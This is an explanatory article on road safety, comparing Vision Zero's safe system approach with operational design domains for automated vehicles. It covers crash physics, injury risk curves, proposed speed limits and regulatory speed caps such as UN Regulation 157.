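# Operational design domains as environment design for automated drivers

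## What are the safe system approach and the operational design domain?

The safe system approach is a kind of road safety policy based on the premise that people will make mistakes on the road. Those who build roads and vehicles and set speed limits are expected to keep these mistakes from killing or seriously injuring anyone. The best-known form of the approach is Vision Zero, which Sweden developed in the mid-1990s. An operational design domain (ODD), a concept from the newer field of automated driving, is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed a particular automated driving system. These might be certain kinds of road, up to a certain speed, in dry weather and by day.

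The two ideas come from different professions, but both accept that the driver has known weaknesses and focus on the driver's surroundings. Road design under the safe system approach changes the environment to suit a fallible driver, while an ODD limits the automated driver to environments that suit it. People who decide where automated vehicles may go face the practical question of how far choosing the environment can replace changing it.

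### How Sweden moved responsibility to the designers

For decades, road safety policy focused mainly on the road user. *Safer Roads with Automated Vehicles?* (2018), a report from the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental think tank, says that high-income countries in the 1950s and 1960s made correcting human error their main goal, with limited results. Crash statistics seemed to support this focus. For instance, the US road safety regulator linked 94% of fatal crashes in 2015 to human error. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators often conclude "human error" by elimination, when they find no mechanical failure or road defect, so a crash at a confusing junction can be recorded as a driver's mistake.

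Sweden began to break with this view on 26 January 1995, when the infrastructure minister, Ines Uusmann, asked the managers of the Swedish Road Administration how many road deaths the country should have as its long-term target. Claes Tingvall, the new director of traffic safety, answered "zero". In *Vision Zero*, a memoir of the policy that he admits is not objective, Tingvall recalls the director general warning him that evening that a traffic safety director who talked about zero would not last long. But Uusmann, whose background was partly in occupational safety, liked the idea. Tingvall had compared the road to a workplace, where an employer may not trade the lives of staff for profit. Parliament adopted Vision Zero in October 1997.

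The policy rests on three rules of shared responsibility, which Tingvall and Haworth (1999), in *Vision Zero*, a conference paper, set out for an Australian audience. In paraphrase:

1. Those who design the road transport system carry the final responsibility for how it is built, run and used, and so for how safe it is as a whole.
2. Road users have to follow the rules that the designers lay down.
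3. When road users break those rules, because they do not know them, do not accept them or cannot keep to them, or when injuries happen anyway, the designers must do more to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

The third rule is the most novel. Under ordinary traffic law, investigators nearly always find that somebody broke a rule before a crash, and the inquiry can stop with that person. Under Vision Zero, designers must also respond to the violation. Tingvall remembers this rule as so controversial that it went in and out of the government's draft from one day to the next. The *Vision Zero* page of Trafikverket, the Swedish Transport Administration, includes road managers, vehicle manufacturers, legislators, commercial transport operators and the police among the designers.

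This responsibility has remained more ethical than legal. Belin and Tillgren's *Vision Zero* evaluates the attempt between 1997 and 2009 to make it a formal duty, under a subtitle about a policy innovation "dashed by interest conflicts". Tingvall still complains that road providers have no road rules, while drivers have many.

Tingvall regards economists' objection to Vision Zero as the most serious. Swedish planners had weighed lives against travel time and money, and VTI, the state's transport research institute, argued that Vision Zero would use society's resources badly. The policy rejects that weighing in one of its ethical rules, which holds that life and health "can never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". But by Tingvall's account, Swedish politicians still set speed limits partly to preserve mobility.

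The milder name "Safe System" came from Australia, where the chief executive of VicRoads, Victoria's road administration, hated the idea of Vision Zero, so the agency's traffic safety staff relabelled it. Tingvall treats the two terms as synonyms. In the International Transport Forum's summary, the approach starts from the facts that people make mistakes and that the human body can absorb only so much force. Under this approach, everyone who designs, manages or uses the roads should share responsibility, and the system should have layers of protection, so that when one part fails another still protects the road user.

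### Fewer deaths, though not always fewer crashes

Vision Zero aims to prevent deaths and lifelong injuries on the roads rather than all crashes. Trafikverket's *This is Vision Zero* treats the mere occurrence of accidents as a secondary problem. Tingvall and Haworth count an injury as serious when the victim does not physically recover within a certain period. The policy therefore largely excludes vehicle damage and injuries that heal. Tingvall and Haworth accept that a safe junction may have more accidents than a less safe one.

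Roundabouts are the standard example. At a junction with traffic lights, a driver who misses a red light can hit another car side-on at full speed. At a roundabout, the same driver has already had to slow down to get round the island, and will probably hit the other car at a shallower angle. Trafitec's *Sikkerhedseffekter af rundkørsler* (2023), a Danish before-and-after study, covered 332 junctions converted to roundabouts. Accidents fell by 27%, injuries by 60% and deaths by 87%, while accidents with only property damage fell by 16%. The study allowed for general traffic safety trends and for regression to the mean, which matters because authorities tend to rebuild junctions after an unusually high number of crashes, and the number would usually fall afterwards even without rebuilding.

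Other estimates of the effect on deaths differ. The meta-analysis *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (2017) pooled 154 estimates from 44 studies and found about 65% fewer fatal accidents and 40% fewer injury accidents, with an ambiguous effect on damage-only accidents. Tingvall recalls a study from early 1995 that found a reduction of more than 90% in the risk of death for car occupants, and calls it the biggest eye-opener of his career in traffic safety. The pooled figure is safer to rely on because few deaths occur at any one set of junctions. In all three sources, though, the reduction is larger for more severe outcomes.

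The 2+1 road is another example, from fast rural routes. *Results*, a presentation by the VTI researcher Vadeby, reports that 25% of deaths on Sweden's national roads in the 1990s occurred on 3,500 km of undivided road, 13 metres wide, out of a network of 100,000 km. Head-on and run-off crashes caused most of these deaths. The remedy was to repaint the surface as three lanes, alternate the direction of the middle lane every one to three kilometres, and install a wire-rope barrier between the two streams of traffic.

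Only 0.3% of people living near the first trial stretch, outside Gävle, were in favour of the 2+1 road with its cable barrier, and Tingvall had to open it in June 1998 because no regional director would come. Within weeks several drivers had hit the barrier without injury, and one of them sent the road administration a cake. Deaths on 2+1 roads eventually fell by 77%, according to Vadeby. The total number of injury crashes barely changed, crashes into the barrier were rather frequent, and average car speeds rose by about 2 km/h on roads with a 90 km/h limit. So drivers had not become more careful, but those who dozed off and drifted left now hit a cable instead of an oncoming lorry.

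Speed matters in both examples because it largely determines how much force reaches the body. Vision Zero therefore bases the speed limit on the kinds of collision that are possible on a road.

Sweden's national road safety record is good, but it does not show how much Vision Zero contributed. *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (Trafikanalys, 2026), the official Swedish statistics, counts 203 road deaths in 2025, the fewest since the Second World War. Deaths per inhabitant have fallen 71% since 2000. Cars improved a great deal over the same years, and Tingvall concedes that many of the measures might have come without Vision Zero. The evidence from individual road designs is stronger because it compares the same kind of place before and after a known change.

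### Automated driving systems and their domains

The vocabulary of automated driving comes mostly from SAE J3016, a document that the engineering association SAE International first issued in 2014. It grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 according to who does what. Three of the levels matter most here, and SAE International's *SAE J3016 (SEP2026)* (2026), the current edition, describes them in new and plainer terms:

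- **Level 2:** the system supports the driver with both steering and speed, and the driver supervises all the time and steps in when needed.
- **Level 3:** the system drives under defined conditions, and a human has to take over after an alert or an evident vehicle malfunction.
- **Level 4:** the system drives under defined conditions, and no human needs to drive in order to reduce the risk.

A Level 5 feature can drive in any conditions that a human driver can manage, rather than only in defined ones. The levels apply to individual features, so one car may have a Level 2 feature for city streets and a Level 3 feature for motorway queues.

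An automated driving system (ADS) is a system at Level 3, 4 or 5. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the previous edition of J3016, defines it as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, quotes a definition of this task as the real-time operational and tactical functions of driving in traffic. These include steering, braking and watching for other road users, but not deciding whether, when and where to travel.

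The ODD limits those excluded decisions. An older wording of SAE J3016, quoted in ACT Research's *What is operational design domain*, defines it as the "specific conditions" in which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is designed to work. The entry *operational design domain* in ISO/TS 14812 (2022), an international vocabulary for transport systems, is nearly identical and adds that the conditions can include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. Its example is a feature that drives only on motorways with fully controlled access, in slow traffic and fair weather, with good lane markings and no roadworks. Engineers have since developed standard formats for listing these conditions.

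A domain exit occurs when conditions stop matching the ODD while the vehicle is driving, for example because fog comes down or the motorway has roadworks. A domain exit, or a system failure that affects driving, calls for what SAE International's *J3016* (2016) terms a fallback. In a fallback, either a person or a system continues driving, or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state in which a crash is less likely than if the trip continued. A Level 3 system asks a human to take over, while a Level 4 system must reach the minimal risk condition without help. *J3016* warns that a Level 3 system able to do all the driving inside its ODD may still be unable to handle every fallback.

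SAE International states that J3016 is a taxonomy and not a safety standard. A manufacturer could use all of its terms correctly and still declare a domain of undivided rural roads at 100 km/h, at night and in rain.

### Changing the environment and choosing it

In Tingvall and Haworth's account of Vision Zero, a society that wants safer roads can invest in roads and vehicles, or it can reduce mobility by lowering speeds or restricting some categories of road user. An ODD fits the last option because it restricts the vehicles that a particular ADS drives. Those vehicles cannot make some trips, but the restriction does not require anyone to rebuild junctions.

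An ODD also protects fewer people than a change to the road does. A roundabout protects everyone who passes through it, including drunk and distracted drivers, whereas an ODD that excludes a dangerous crossroads leaves it just as dangerous for everyone else. Inside its ODD, the automated vehicle still shares the road with human drivers, who make mistakes.

Under the safe system approach, designers start with the crash and work back to a road layout in which people survive it. An operational design domain (ODD) instead specifies the conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, and leaves open what happens if it fails in them. An ODD may make errors survivable, as with a campus shuttle that runs at walking pace, or it may only make them rarer.

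In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), Anders Lie, Claes Tingvall, Maria Håkansson and Ola Boström argue that the safe system principle also applies to machines. They expect automated vehicles to stay sober and alert but also to misread situations, sometimes in ways nobody yet knows about, and they doubt that machines can match the human ability to act "approximately right" when something new happens. They conclude that "the system must be adapted for the failing machines". In practice, this means that an automated car travelling at ordinary speeds needs the same crash protection as any other car, and that the roads may need changes too.

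This argument, made by two of the people who built Vision Zero and two co-authors from industry, rests on principle rather than on crash data from automated vehicles. The International Transport Forum had reached the same view in 2018, but Lie contributed to that report, so it offers little independent support. The argument is still sound for physical protection, since a median barrier stops a car that crosses the centre line whether the cause was a tired human or a faulty sensor. It is less secure for the other half of safe road design, the layouts that prompt people to slow down by looking narrow or unfamiliar. Those work through human perception, and an ADS may not react to them at all.

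## How does speed decide whether an error is survivable?

Speed determines how far a vehicle travels while its driver, human or automated, notices a danger and brakes. If there is a crash, speed at impact determines how much energy the vehicles, the roadside and people's bodies have to absorb. The physics is the same for both kinds of driver, but their reaction times and their reasons for missing a hazard differ.

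### Energy and stopping distance

A vehicle of mass m travelling at speed v has kinetic energy

E = ½mv²

A car's kinetic energy increases with the square of its speed. A 1,500 kg car has about 145 kilojoules at 50 km/h and 52 at 30 km/h, so 1.7 times the speed gives it 2.8 times the energy.

To stop, the brakes must turn all of that energy into heat. A car that slows at a constant rate a needs a force of ma, and over a distance d this force does work equal to mad. Setting mad equal to ½mv² gives a braking distance of v²/2a. The mass cancels out, so a heavy car and a light one that slow at the same rate need the same distance. Before the brakes act, the car also covers v·t at full speed, where t is the reaction time. Together:

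stopping distance = v·t + v²/2a

A braking car loses most of its speed in the second half of its braking distance. At the halfway point it has lost half its kinetic energy but still has 71% of its speed, so a car that began at 50 km/h is doing 35. Under hard braking of 8 m/s², a car that reaches an obstacle four metres before it would have stopped hits it at 29 km/h.

Mass matters again in the collision itself. Injuries to people inside a vehicle depend mainly on delta-V, the change of velocity that the vehicle undergoes. In the Road Safety Foundation's *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a literature review by a British charity, delta-V is the best predictor of injury severity. It follows from the conservation of momentum. If two vehicles crumple together and move on as one, each takes a share of the closing speed (the speed at which they approach each other) equal to the other vehicle's share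 of the total mass:

delta-V of vehicle 1 = closing speed × m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

Two identical cars that meet head-on at 60 km/h each have a closing speed of 120 km/h, and each has a delta-V of 60 km/h. If one car instead hits the side of the other at 60 km/h while the other is stationary, each has a delta-V of 30 km/h. When a 1,500 kg car meets a 40-tonne lorry, the car's speed changes by 96% of the closing speed. When a car hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian's speed changes by almost all of it.

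### How much a body can take

Researchers study what these forces do to people by collecting data on crashes with an estimated impact speed or delta-V and fitting an S-shaped curve to the share of victims who died or were seriously injured. "Serious" usually means level 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 for minor injuries to 6 for injuries that doctors cannot currently treat.

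*The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality* (Hussain, Feng and colleagues, 2019) pooled the available studies, 15 of which covered deaths among about 36,000 pedestrians. The odds of death rose by 11% with each extra km/h. The risk of death was 5% at an impact speed of 30 km/h, 10% at 37, 50% at 59 and 90% at 80. Interpolating with the paper's odds ratio gives a risk of a little under 30% at 50 km/h.

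That curve may still be too steep. Investigators tend to document the worst crashes, so early studies used samples with too many deaths, and some put the risk of death at 60 km/h as high as 80 or 90%. An earlier review that Hussain and colleagues discuss put it at about 20%. Only five of the 20 studies in their own analysis corrected for the excess of deaths, and they also found signs of publication bias. One of the corrected studies, a 2010 British analysis that the Road Safety Foundation reprints, estimated the risk at only 7% at 48 km/h and 31% at 64 km/h. Estimates at ordinary urban speeds therefore differ by a factor of three or four, although every curve rises steeply somewhere between 30 and 80 km/h.

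Serious injury begins at lower speeds than death. The Road Safety Foundation cites one estimate of a 10% risk of serious injury at 20 km/h, and another that puts the same risk at 29 km/h for a pedestrian aged 46. Older people are more fragile. Most people would therefore survive an impact at 30 km/h, but it could still seriously injure them.

Car occupants have a crumple zone, a belt and an airbag, at least from the front. For belted British drivers in crashes between 2000 and 2009, the same 2010 analysis gives these risks of death:

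| Delta-V | Frontal impact | Side impact |
|---|---|---|
| 48 km/h | 3% | 25% |
| 64 km/h | 17% | 85% |
| 80 km/h | 60% | no estimate |

Side impacts kill at a much lower delta-V than frontal impacts because the door leaves little room for structure between the occupant and the other car. This helps explain why roundabouts prevent so many deaths.

Most researchers in the field call a speed "safe" if no more than 10% of collisions at that speed cause death or serious injury. They use 10% for practical reasons, because data on serious injuries at low speeds are too sparse to support a lower threshold. Studies that use this threshold still arrive at different speeds. An Australian team cited by the Road Safety Foundation reached 10% at a delta-V of 30 km/h in head-on crashes. Lübbe, Jeppsson and colleagues (2024), in *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads*, used German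 data on modern cars and reached it at an impact speed of 70 to 75 km/h. Their head-on figure fell to 25 km/h when they counted injuries of at least moderate severity. Some leg injuries graded as moderate last for life, so the choice of injury level can matter more than the choice of dataset.

### Mean speed and deaths

Injury risk curves start from a crash that has already happened. The power model covers both moments at once by relating the mean speed of traffic to the number of deaths:

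deaths after / deaths before = (speed after / speed before)ˣ

The Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson modelled the number of accidents as proportional to mean speed raised to an exponent. From the laws of kinetic energy, he derived exponents of 2 for injury accidents, 3 for those with serious or fatal injuries and 4 for fatal ones. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, tested the model on changes in speed limits and enforcement. They left out speed humps and similar measures, which alter the road as well as the speed. Their best estimates of the exponents are 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury accidents. With these values, the model predicts about 25% fewer deaths and 18% fewer injury accidents if mean speed falls by 5%, from 80 to 76 km/h.

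The exact exponent is uncertain. Elvik and colleagues had only 18 estimates for deaths, while earlier reviews drew on several hundred estimates in total, and they excluded implausible results at the highest speeds from their preferred figure. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, gives an older best estimate of 4.6. An exponential model, in which each km/h has the same proportional effect at any starting speed, fits the data equally well. With a coefficient of 0.08, it predicts 27% fewer deaths for the same reduction of 4 km/h.

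Elvik and colleagues found no sign that better cars have weakened the link between speed and deaths, and suggest that safety technology may even have strengthened it. An older car might have crashed at both 50 and 55 km/h, whereas a car with electronic stability control and emergency brake assistance may avoid the crash at 50 but not at 55. Automated vehicles rely even more on timely braking, so the same reasoning should apply to them. However, the exponents that describe this link come from human traffic and combine the frequency of crashes with their severity. An automated driving system (ADS) may change the frequency a great deal without changing how severely a given impact injures someone.

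US statistics have a similar pattern. In 2024, according to the insurer-funded IIHS, speeding was a factor in 8% of damage-only crashes and 13% of crashes with injuries or deaths, and speed-related crashes accounted for 29% of road deaths. Some of that increase probably comes from other habits of people who speed, such as drinking, so the before-and-after studies are better evidence.

### Speed limits that start from the crash

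Tingvall and Haworth put numbers on Vision Zero's principle that the possible collisions on a road should determine its speed limit. They proposed four long-term maximum speeds:

- **30 km/h** where a car can hit a pedestrian.
- **50 km/h** at junctions where a car can hit the side of another.
- **70 km/h** where cars can meet head-on.
- **100 km/h or more** where neither side nor frontal impacts between cars are possible and a car can hit only the infrastructure.

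The figures assume the best-designed vehicles of the time, with everyone wearing a seat belt. They also treat impact speed as equal to travel speed, with no reduction for braking, so they still apply when a driver never sees the danger.

They were less well founded as numbers, because no data existed in 1999 to check them. Practitioners later supported them with curves that Per Wramborg published in 2005, but the Road Safety Foundation finds several faults in those curves. They cover deaths but not serious injuries, they leave out motorcycles and lorries, and nobody knows whether their speeds are impact speeds or changes of velocity (delta-V). The difference is large at junctions, where a car that hits an identical stationary car at 50 km/h produces a delta-V of only 25 km/h. When two identical cars collide head-on at 70 km/h each, both have a delta-V of 70 km/h, which in the British data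 means a risk of death of very roughly 30%. For the cars of the 2000s, 70 km/h was therefore too high a limit on undivided roads unless drivers braked before impact.

In *Cars Are Driven on Roads, Joint Visions and Modern Technologies* (2011), Eugensson, Ivarsson and colleagues also accounted for braking. Two of the four authors worked for Volvo Cars and two for the Swedish Transport Administration, and they wanted to divide responsibility between the car and the road. The car would have to protect people in a given type of crash up to an agreed speed, and above that speed the road would have to rule out that type of crash, for instance with a median barrier.

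Their limit for places where cars meet pedestrians was 40 km/h, on the assumption that the car would brake to 30 km/h before hitting the pedestrian. For head-on crashes the limit was 80 km/h. Lie and colleagues explain that the best cars could slow by 20 km/h before impact, and that occupants could survive a delta-V of 60 km/h without life-threatening injuries. In both cases the braking removes 44% of the car's kinetic energy. Lie and colleagues describe the method as working backward through the chain of events, from what the body tolerates, to what the car's structure and restraints absorb, to how much the brakes can slow the car before impact. A car with weaker protection or weaker brakes therefore has a lower safe speed on the same road.

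This raised the permitted speeds by 10 km/h in each case, but a pedestrian where cars may drive at 40 km/h is only as safe as one under the 1999 limit if the automatic braking works. Eugensson and colleagues saw a related danger that barriers might be built years after the cars designed to rely on them. They noted that some overlap between car and infrastructure safety measures could save more lives in the meantime.

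### The 2030 car

The most ambitious version comes from Rizzi, Boström and colleagues, in *Proposed Speed Limits for the 2030 Motor Vehicle* (2023). Seven road safety experts, including Tingvall and staff from the Swedish Transport Administration, an insurer and two suppliers of safety technology, discussed each type of collision until they agreed on a speed for it. They drew on published crash studies but did no crash analysis of their own, and they describe their method as mostly logical deduction. Their limits apply to roads where every motor vehicle is from model year 2030 or later, which they expect in Sweden by about 2050.

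The experts assumed that the 2030 car needs about 0.5 seconds on average from detecting a hazard to full braking, and that its sensor horizon is about three seconds' travel. The car limits its speed so that it can always stop within that horizon, and the driver cannot switch this limit off. The limit barely restricts driving on a dry road, where a car with braking of 8 m/s² and a half-second reaction can stop within three seconds' travel from any speed up to 144 km/h. On ice, where braking might reach only 1 m/s², the limit falls to 18 km/h. The experts left out automatic emergency steering because its reliability was still unclear.

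For pedestrians they set the acceptable impact speed at zero. Even a slow car can knock a person to the ground or run over them, and either can cause serious injury. The car must therefore stop in time, and the limit depends on how early it can see people:

- **5–7 km/h**, walking pace, where pedestrians and cars share the space, and also beside parked cars or other obstacles from behind which someone may step out.
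- **40 km/h** where the sensors have a clear view and no pedestrian can reach the car's path within one to two seconds.

The stopping formula supports both figures. At 7 km/h the car stops in 1.2 metres. At 40 km/h it needs 13 metres, a distance it would cover in 1.2 seconds at constant speed, just inside the experts' margin.

For the other collisions, the experts accepted some impact and reasoned as in 2011. Cyclists should survive a closing speed of 20 km/h without serious injury if they wear helmets and cars have softer fronts and sides. Braking takes off another 20 km/h, so the limit is again 40. For head-on crashes between cars, the experts allowed each car to hit at 60 km/h after braking from 80. In a head-on crash with a lorry, the car's delta-V is nearly the full closing speed, so each vehicle may hit at no more than 30 km/h and travel at no more than 50. At junctions, they accepted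 a delta-V of 40 km/h and recommended a speed limit of 60. A 3,500 kg car that hits a stationary 1,500 kg car at 60 km/h gives the lighter car a delta-V of 42, close to the accepted level. Where lorries or motorcycles cross, they recommended 40 km/h but conceded that motorcyclists may still face more than a very low risk.

Several speed limits depend on the roadside. A car sliding sideways should hit a tree at no more than 30 km/h, so the limit can be around 60 km/h if the road has a few metres of clear ground beside it where the car can slow down. The experts also recommend 60 km/h on roads without wildlife fencing, because a moose tends to go over the bonnet and into the windscreen, where the car's structure is weak. They allow 100 km/h or more on roads with continuous barriers in the middle and at the sides.

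The Road Safety Foundation recommended much lower speeds in 2025 after its own expert workshop, which used existing injury data instead of the expected abilities of future cars. The table shows these speeds converted from miles per hour.

| Possible collision | Tingvall and Haworth | Rizzi and colleagues | Road Safety Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 km/h | 5–7 km/h, or 40 with a clear view | 16 or 32 km/h |
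| Side impact at a junction | 50 km/h | 60 km/h, or 40 with lorries | 48 km/h, or 32 with lorries |
| Head-on | 70 km/h | 80 km/h, or 50 with lorries | 48 km/h, or 32 with lorries |
| Neither side nor head-on impact | 100+ km/h | 100+ km/h | no single figure |

The widest disagreement concerns undivided roads. Rizzi and colleagues' figure of 80 km/h requires occupants to withstand an impact at 60 km/h, whereas a US analysis they cite puts the 10% risk of serious injury at 53 km/h, a gap they expect better crash protection to close. Lübbe and colleagues also arrive at 80 km/h, but Lübbe was one of the seven experts and the later study reuses their assumption that braking removes 20 km/h, so the two results are only partly independent. The seven experts doubt that braking will help much in small-overlap crashes, where only the corners of two cars meet. They also left out some collisions, including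 frontal ones between cars and motorcycles, and expect very old occupants to remain at higher risk.

The proposal's structure is useful for automated vehicles even if some of its numbers prove wrong. It ties speed to grip, sightlines, barriers and the presence of lorries or pedestrians, and an operational design domain (ODD) can include such conditions. An ODD with a single top speed for a whole city would leave most of them out.

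### When the machine does not see the pedestrian

The benefit of a fast reaction is easy to calculate. Take braking at 8 m/s², a half-second reaction for the machine and 1.5 seconds for an attentive human:

| Driver and speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human at 50 km/h | 20.8 m | 12.1 m | 33 m |
| Human at 30 km/h | 12.5 m | 4.3 m | 17 m |
| Machine at 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 12.1 m | 19 m |
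| Machine at 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 4.3 m | 8.5 m |

Suppose a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead. A human driving at 30 km/h stops in time, and a machine driving at 50 km/h stops a metre short of the child. A human driving at 50 km/h reaches the child before touching the brakes. A machine that detects people reliably is therefore nearly as safe for pedestrians at 50 km/h as a human is at 30 km/h, which is the best argument for letting automated vehicles drive faster than people on the same street.

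The advantage shrinks when the machine can't see far ahead. If the child comes out from between parked cars 10 metres ahead, the machine at 50 km/h has three metres left for braking and hits the child at 43 km/h, even though its sensors and software have worked perfectly. At 30 km/h it would have stopped in time. Gentle braking also lengthens the stopping distance. Lie and colleagues mention 0.2 g, about 2 m/s², as the upper end of normal, comfortable braking, and at that rate the machine needs 56 metres to stop from 50 km/h.

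If the system fails to detect the child, or mistakes the child for something harmless, it does not brake. Its reaction time of 0.5 seconds does not matter, because it starts only with detection. The car hits the child at its travel speed of 50 km/h, as it would with an inattentive human driver, and the risk of death is nearly 30% on the pooled pedestrian curve. At 30 km/h the same failure carries a risk of about 5%. A softer car front may help a little, but the main protection left is a lower travel speed, whether the operator chooses it or a legal cap imposes it. Rizzi and colleagues accept that cars will still hit a few people, so they want manufacturers to keep designing car fronts that protect pedestrians.

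## Do speed caps on automated vehicles do the work of safe speed limits?

Regulators and manufacturers have capped the speed of several kinds of automated vehicle, and some of these caps were low enough that most pedestrians would survive an impact. But they mostly based the caps on what the sensors and software could handle, and they raised the caps as the technology improved. Vision Zero bases speed limits on the crashes that are possible on a road, so better sensors justify a higher limit only if they lower the speed at impact.

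### Where the caps came from

UN Regulation 157 set the first international cap. It covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways, and limited it to 60 km/h when the regulation took effect in January 2021. Prime Mover's *UN adopts first binding regulation for Level 3 autonomous trucks* describes the intended use as traffic jams and other slow-moving traffic. Germany had already proposed a limit of 130 km/h in September 2020. According to the session report in *UN R157* (2020), on the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs, eleven delegations were broadly in favour and Switzerland objected. The 130 km/h limit came into force in January 2023.

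The amended *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) ties a car's top speed to how far ahead it can reliably detect a target. The manufacturer must declare a range of at least 46 metres for 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h. These distances assume braking at 5 m/s². Above 60 km/h, they equal the braking distance plus roughly half a second of travel. On a slippery road or in poor visibility, the system must slow down enough to stop before reaching a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes if the human fails to take over, presumably because a car that stops in a fast lane endangers the traffic behind it.

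None of these figures is based on what a human body can survive. At speeds up to 60 km/h, Regulation 157 requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view. Above that, it requires only strategies that reduce the potential for a collision. It protects people from deadly impacts by limiting the system to roads where the law bans pedestrians and cyclists and a physical separation keeps oncoming traffic apart. Tingvall and Haworth allowed 100 km/h or more under very similar conditions. These road restrictions therefore achieve part of what a safe speed limit would, but someone who gets out of a broken-down car on such a motorway still has little protection.

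Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a Level 3 feature, was limited to 60 km/h when it went on sale in Germany in 2022, as Basic Tutorials reported. In December 2024 the German vehicle authority approved it for 95 km/h, which is enough to keep up with lorries in the right-hand lane. Mercedes left the feature out of the revised S-Class it presented in January 2026.

The 25 mph (40 km/h) cap on the R2, a delivery vehicle without seats from the Californian company Nuro, came instead from the upper limit of a US legal class, the low-speed vehicle, which regulators created in 1998 for vehicles resembling golf carts. Vehicles in this class do not have to meet the crash standards for ordinary cars, so the cap reflects what occupants can survive, but the R2 carried no occupants. A pedestrian hit at 40 km/h has a risk of death a little above 10% on the pooled curve. Nuro gave its next model a top speed of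 45 mph (72 km/h) and an external airbag to protect pedestrians. In 2024, the company turned to licensing its driving software to other companies.

Automated shuttles come closest to a safe speed in Vision Zero's sense. The French companies EasyMile and Navya built small driverless buses for campuses and short fixed routes. These had top speeds of about 25 km/h and often ran slower in service. Most pedestrians would survive an impact at that speed even if the shuttle did not brake. The low speed also compensated for limited software, and Lie and colleagues expected such vehicles to handle more complicated situations step by step. Newer designs are faster. The German manufacturer Holon, for example, designed its shuttle for up to 60 km/h.

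### Global rules without a number

The newest international rules, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, contain no general speed cap. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. They consist of two parallel texts because countries approve vehicles under different treaties.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a draft of one of the texts, finds that the draft contains no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers must describe the operational design domain (ODD), including the speed limits of its roads, and the automated driving system (ADS) must not cause a collision. If a collision is unavoidable, the ADS must aim to make it less severe. This last duty resembles Vision Zero, but it applies only once a collision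 is unavoidable, after the travel speed has been set.

The drafters preferred to judge each manufacturer's case for safety as a whole. The session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on safety management, documented arguments and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. An approval authority could still reject an argument for driving at 50 km/h past parked cars, but the rules do not set the speed at which it should. The text for countries that approve vehicles before sale is not yet binding. The United Nations received the draft on 28 July, and under its notice (2026) the regulation counts as adopted unless objections arrive within six months.

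### Stopping for any foreseeable obstruction

Lie and colleagues expect automated cars to drive more slowly than other traffic even without a speed cap. Article 13 of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty on which most countries base their traffic rules, requires drivers to choose a speed at which they can stop within their range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction. Human drivers often break this rule in darkness, rain and fog, and when passing a bus that a child might run out from behind. A manufacturer can hardly program a car to break it. The automated car must therefore obey the posted limit and also drive slowly enough to stop within the range of its sensors.

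This standard is stricter than Vision Zero. A car that brakes from 40 to 30 km/h before it hits a pedestrian satisfies the speed limits that Eugensson and colleagues proposed in 2011, but it violates Article 13, which requires that the car not hit the pedestrian. Lie and colleagues think the public will demand this too. They estimate that a Swedish car is involved in a death about once in 25,000 years of use and in a serious injury about once in 2,500. Crashes without serious injury are many times more common, and Lie and colleagues expect people to find even those unacceptable in a fully automated car.

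How much slower the car must be depends on the clear distance ahead and on how hard it brakes. With a half-second reaction, the stopping formula gives these maximum speeds:

| Clear distance ahead | Gentle braking (2 m/s²) | Firm braking (5 m/s²) | Emergency braking (8 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 19 km/h | 28 km/h | 33 km/h |
| 50 m | 47 km/h | 72 km/h | 88 km/h |
| 100 m | 68 km/h | 105 km/h | 130 km/h |

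The prediction has mostly been wrong for robotaxis, which are taxis without a human driver. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs them at ordinary street speeds in several US cities and began offering motorway trips to the public in November 2025. The United States is not a party to the Vienna Convention, but Waymo's cars could comply with Article 13 on an open road anyway, because a car that reliably detects obstacles 100 metres ahead and brakes firmly can travel at 105 km/h. Lie and colleagues thought that better sensing would raise acceptable speeds only marginally as long as errors still occur. They were right to warn about missed detections, which no sensor range prevents, but they underestimated how much speed a longer range allows when detection works.

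The argument is much stronger where something blocks the view. Cameras and lasers can't detect what is behind a parked van, and a car with 10 metres of clear road can stop in time only from 33 km/h or less, even with emergency braking. How fast it may go then depends on what counts as "foreseeable". If the word covers only people already in view, a car may pass a row of parked cars at the speed limit. If it also covers a child who might step out between them, the car should slow to something like the 5–7 km/h that Rizzi and colleagues proposed for such places, which few human drivers do.

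Lie and colleagues' bus example has also become a practical problem. In November 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

### Safety and the rider's wish for speed

A car that can drive at a safe speed will do so only if its developers program it to. To examine how much this matters, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) sorted more than 5,000 US crashes that investigators had studied in detail by the driver's error, in *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?* (2020). Errors of sensing and perceiving alone explained 24% of the crashes, and incapacity, for instance from alcohol or sleep, explained another 10%. A machine with good sensors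 would avoid these crashes, about a third of the total, because it sees well and does not get drunk or tired.

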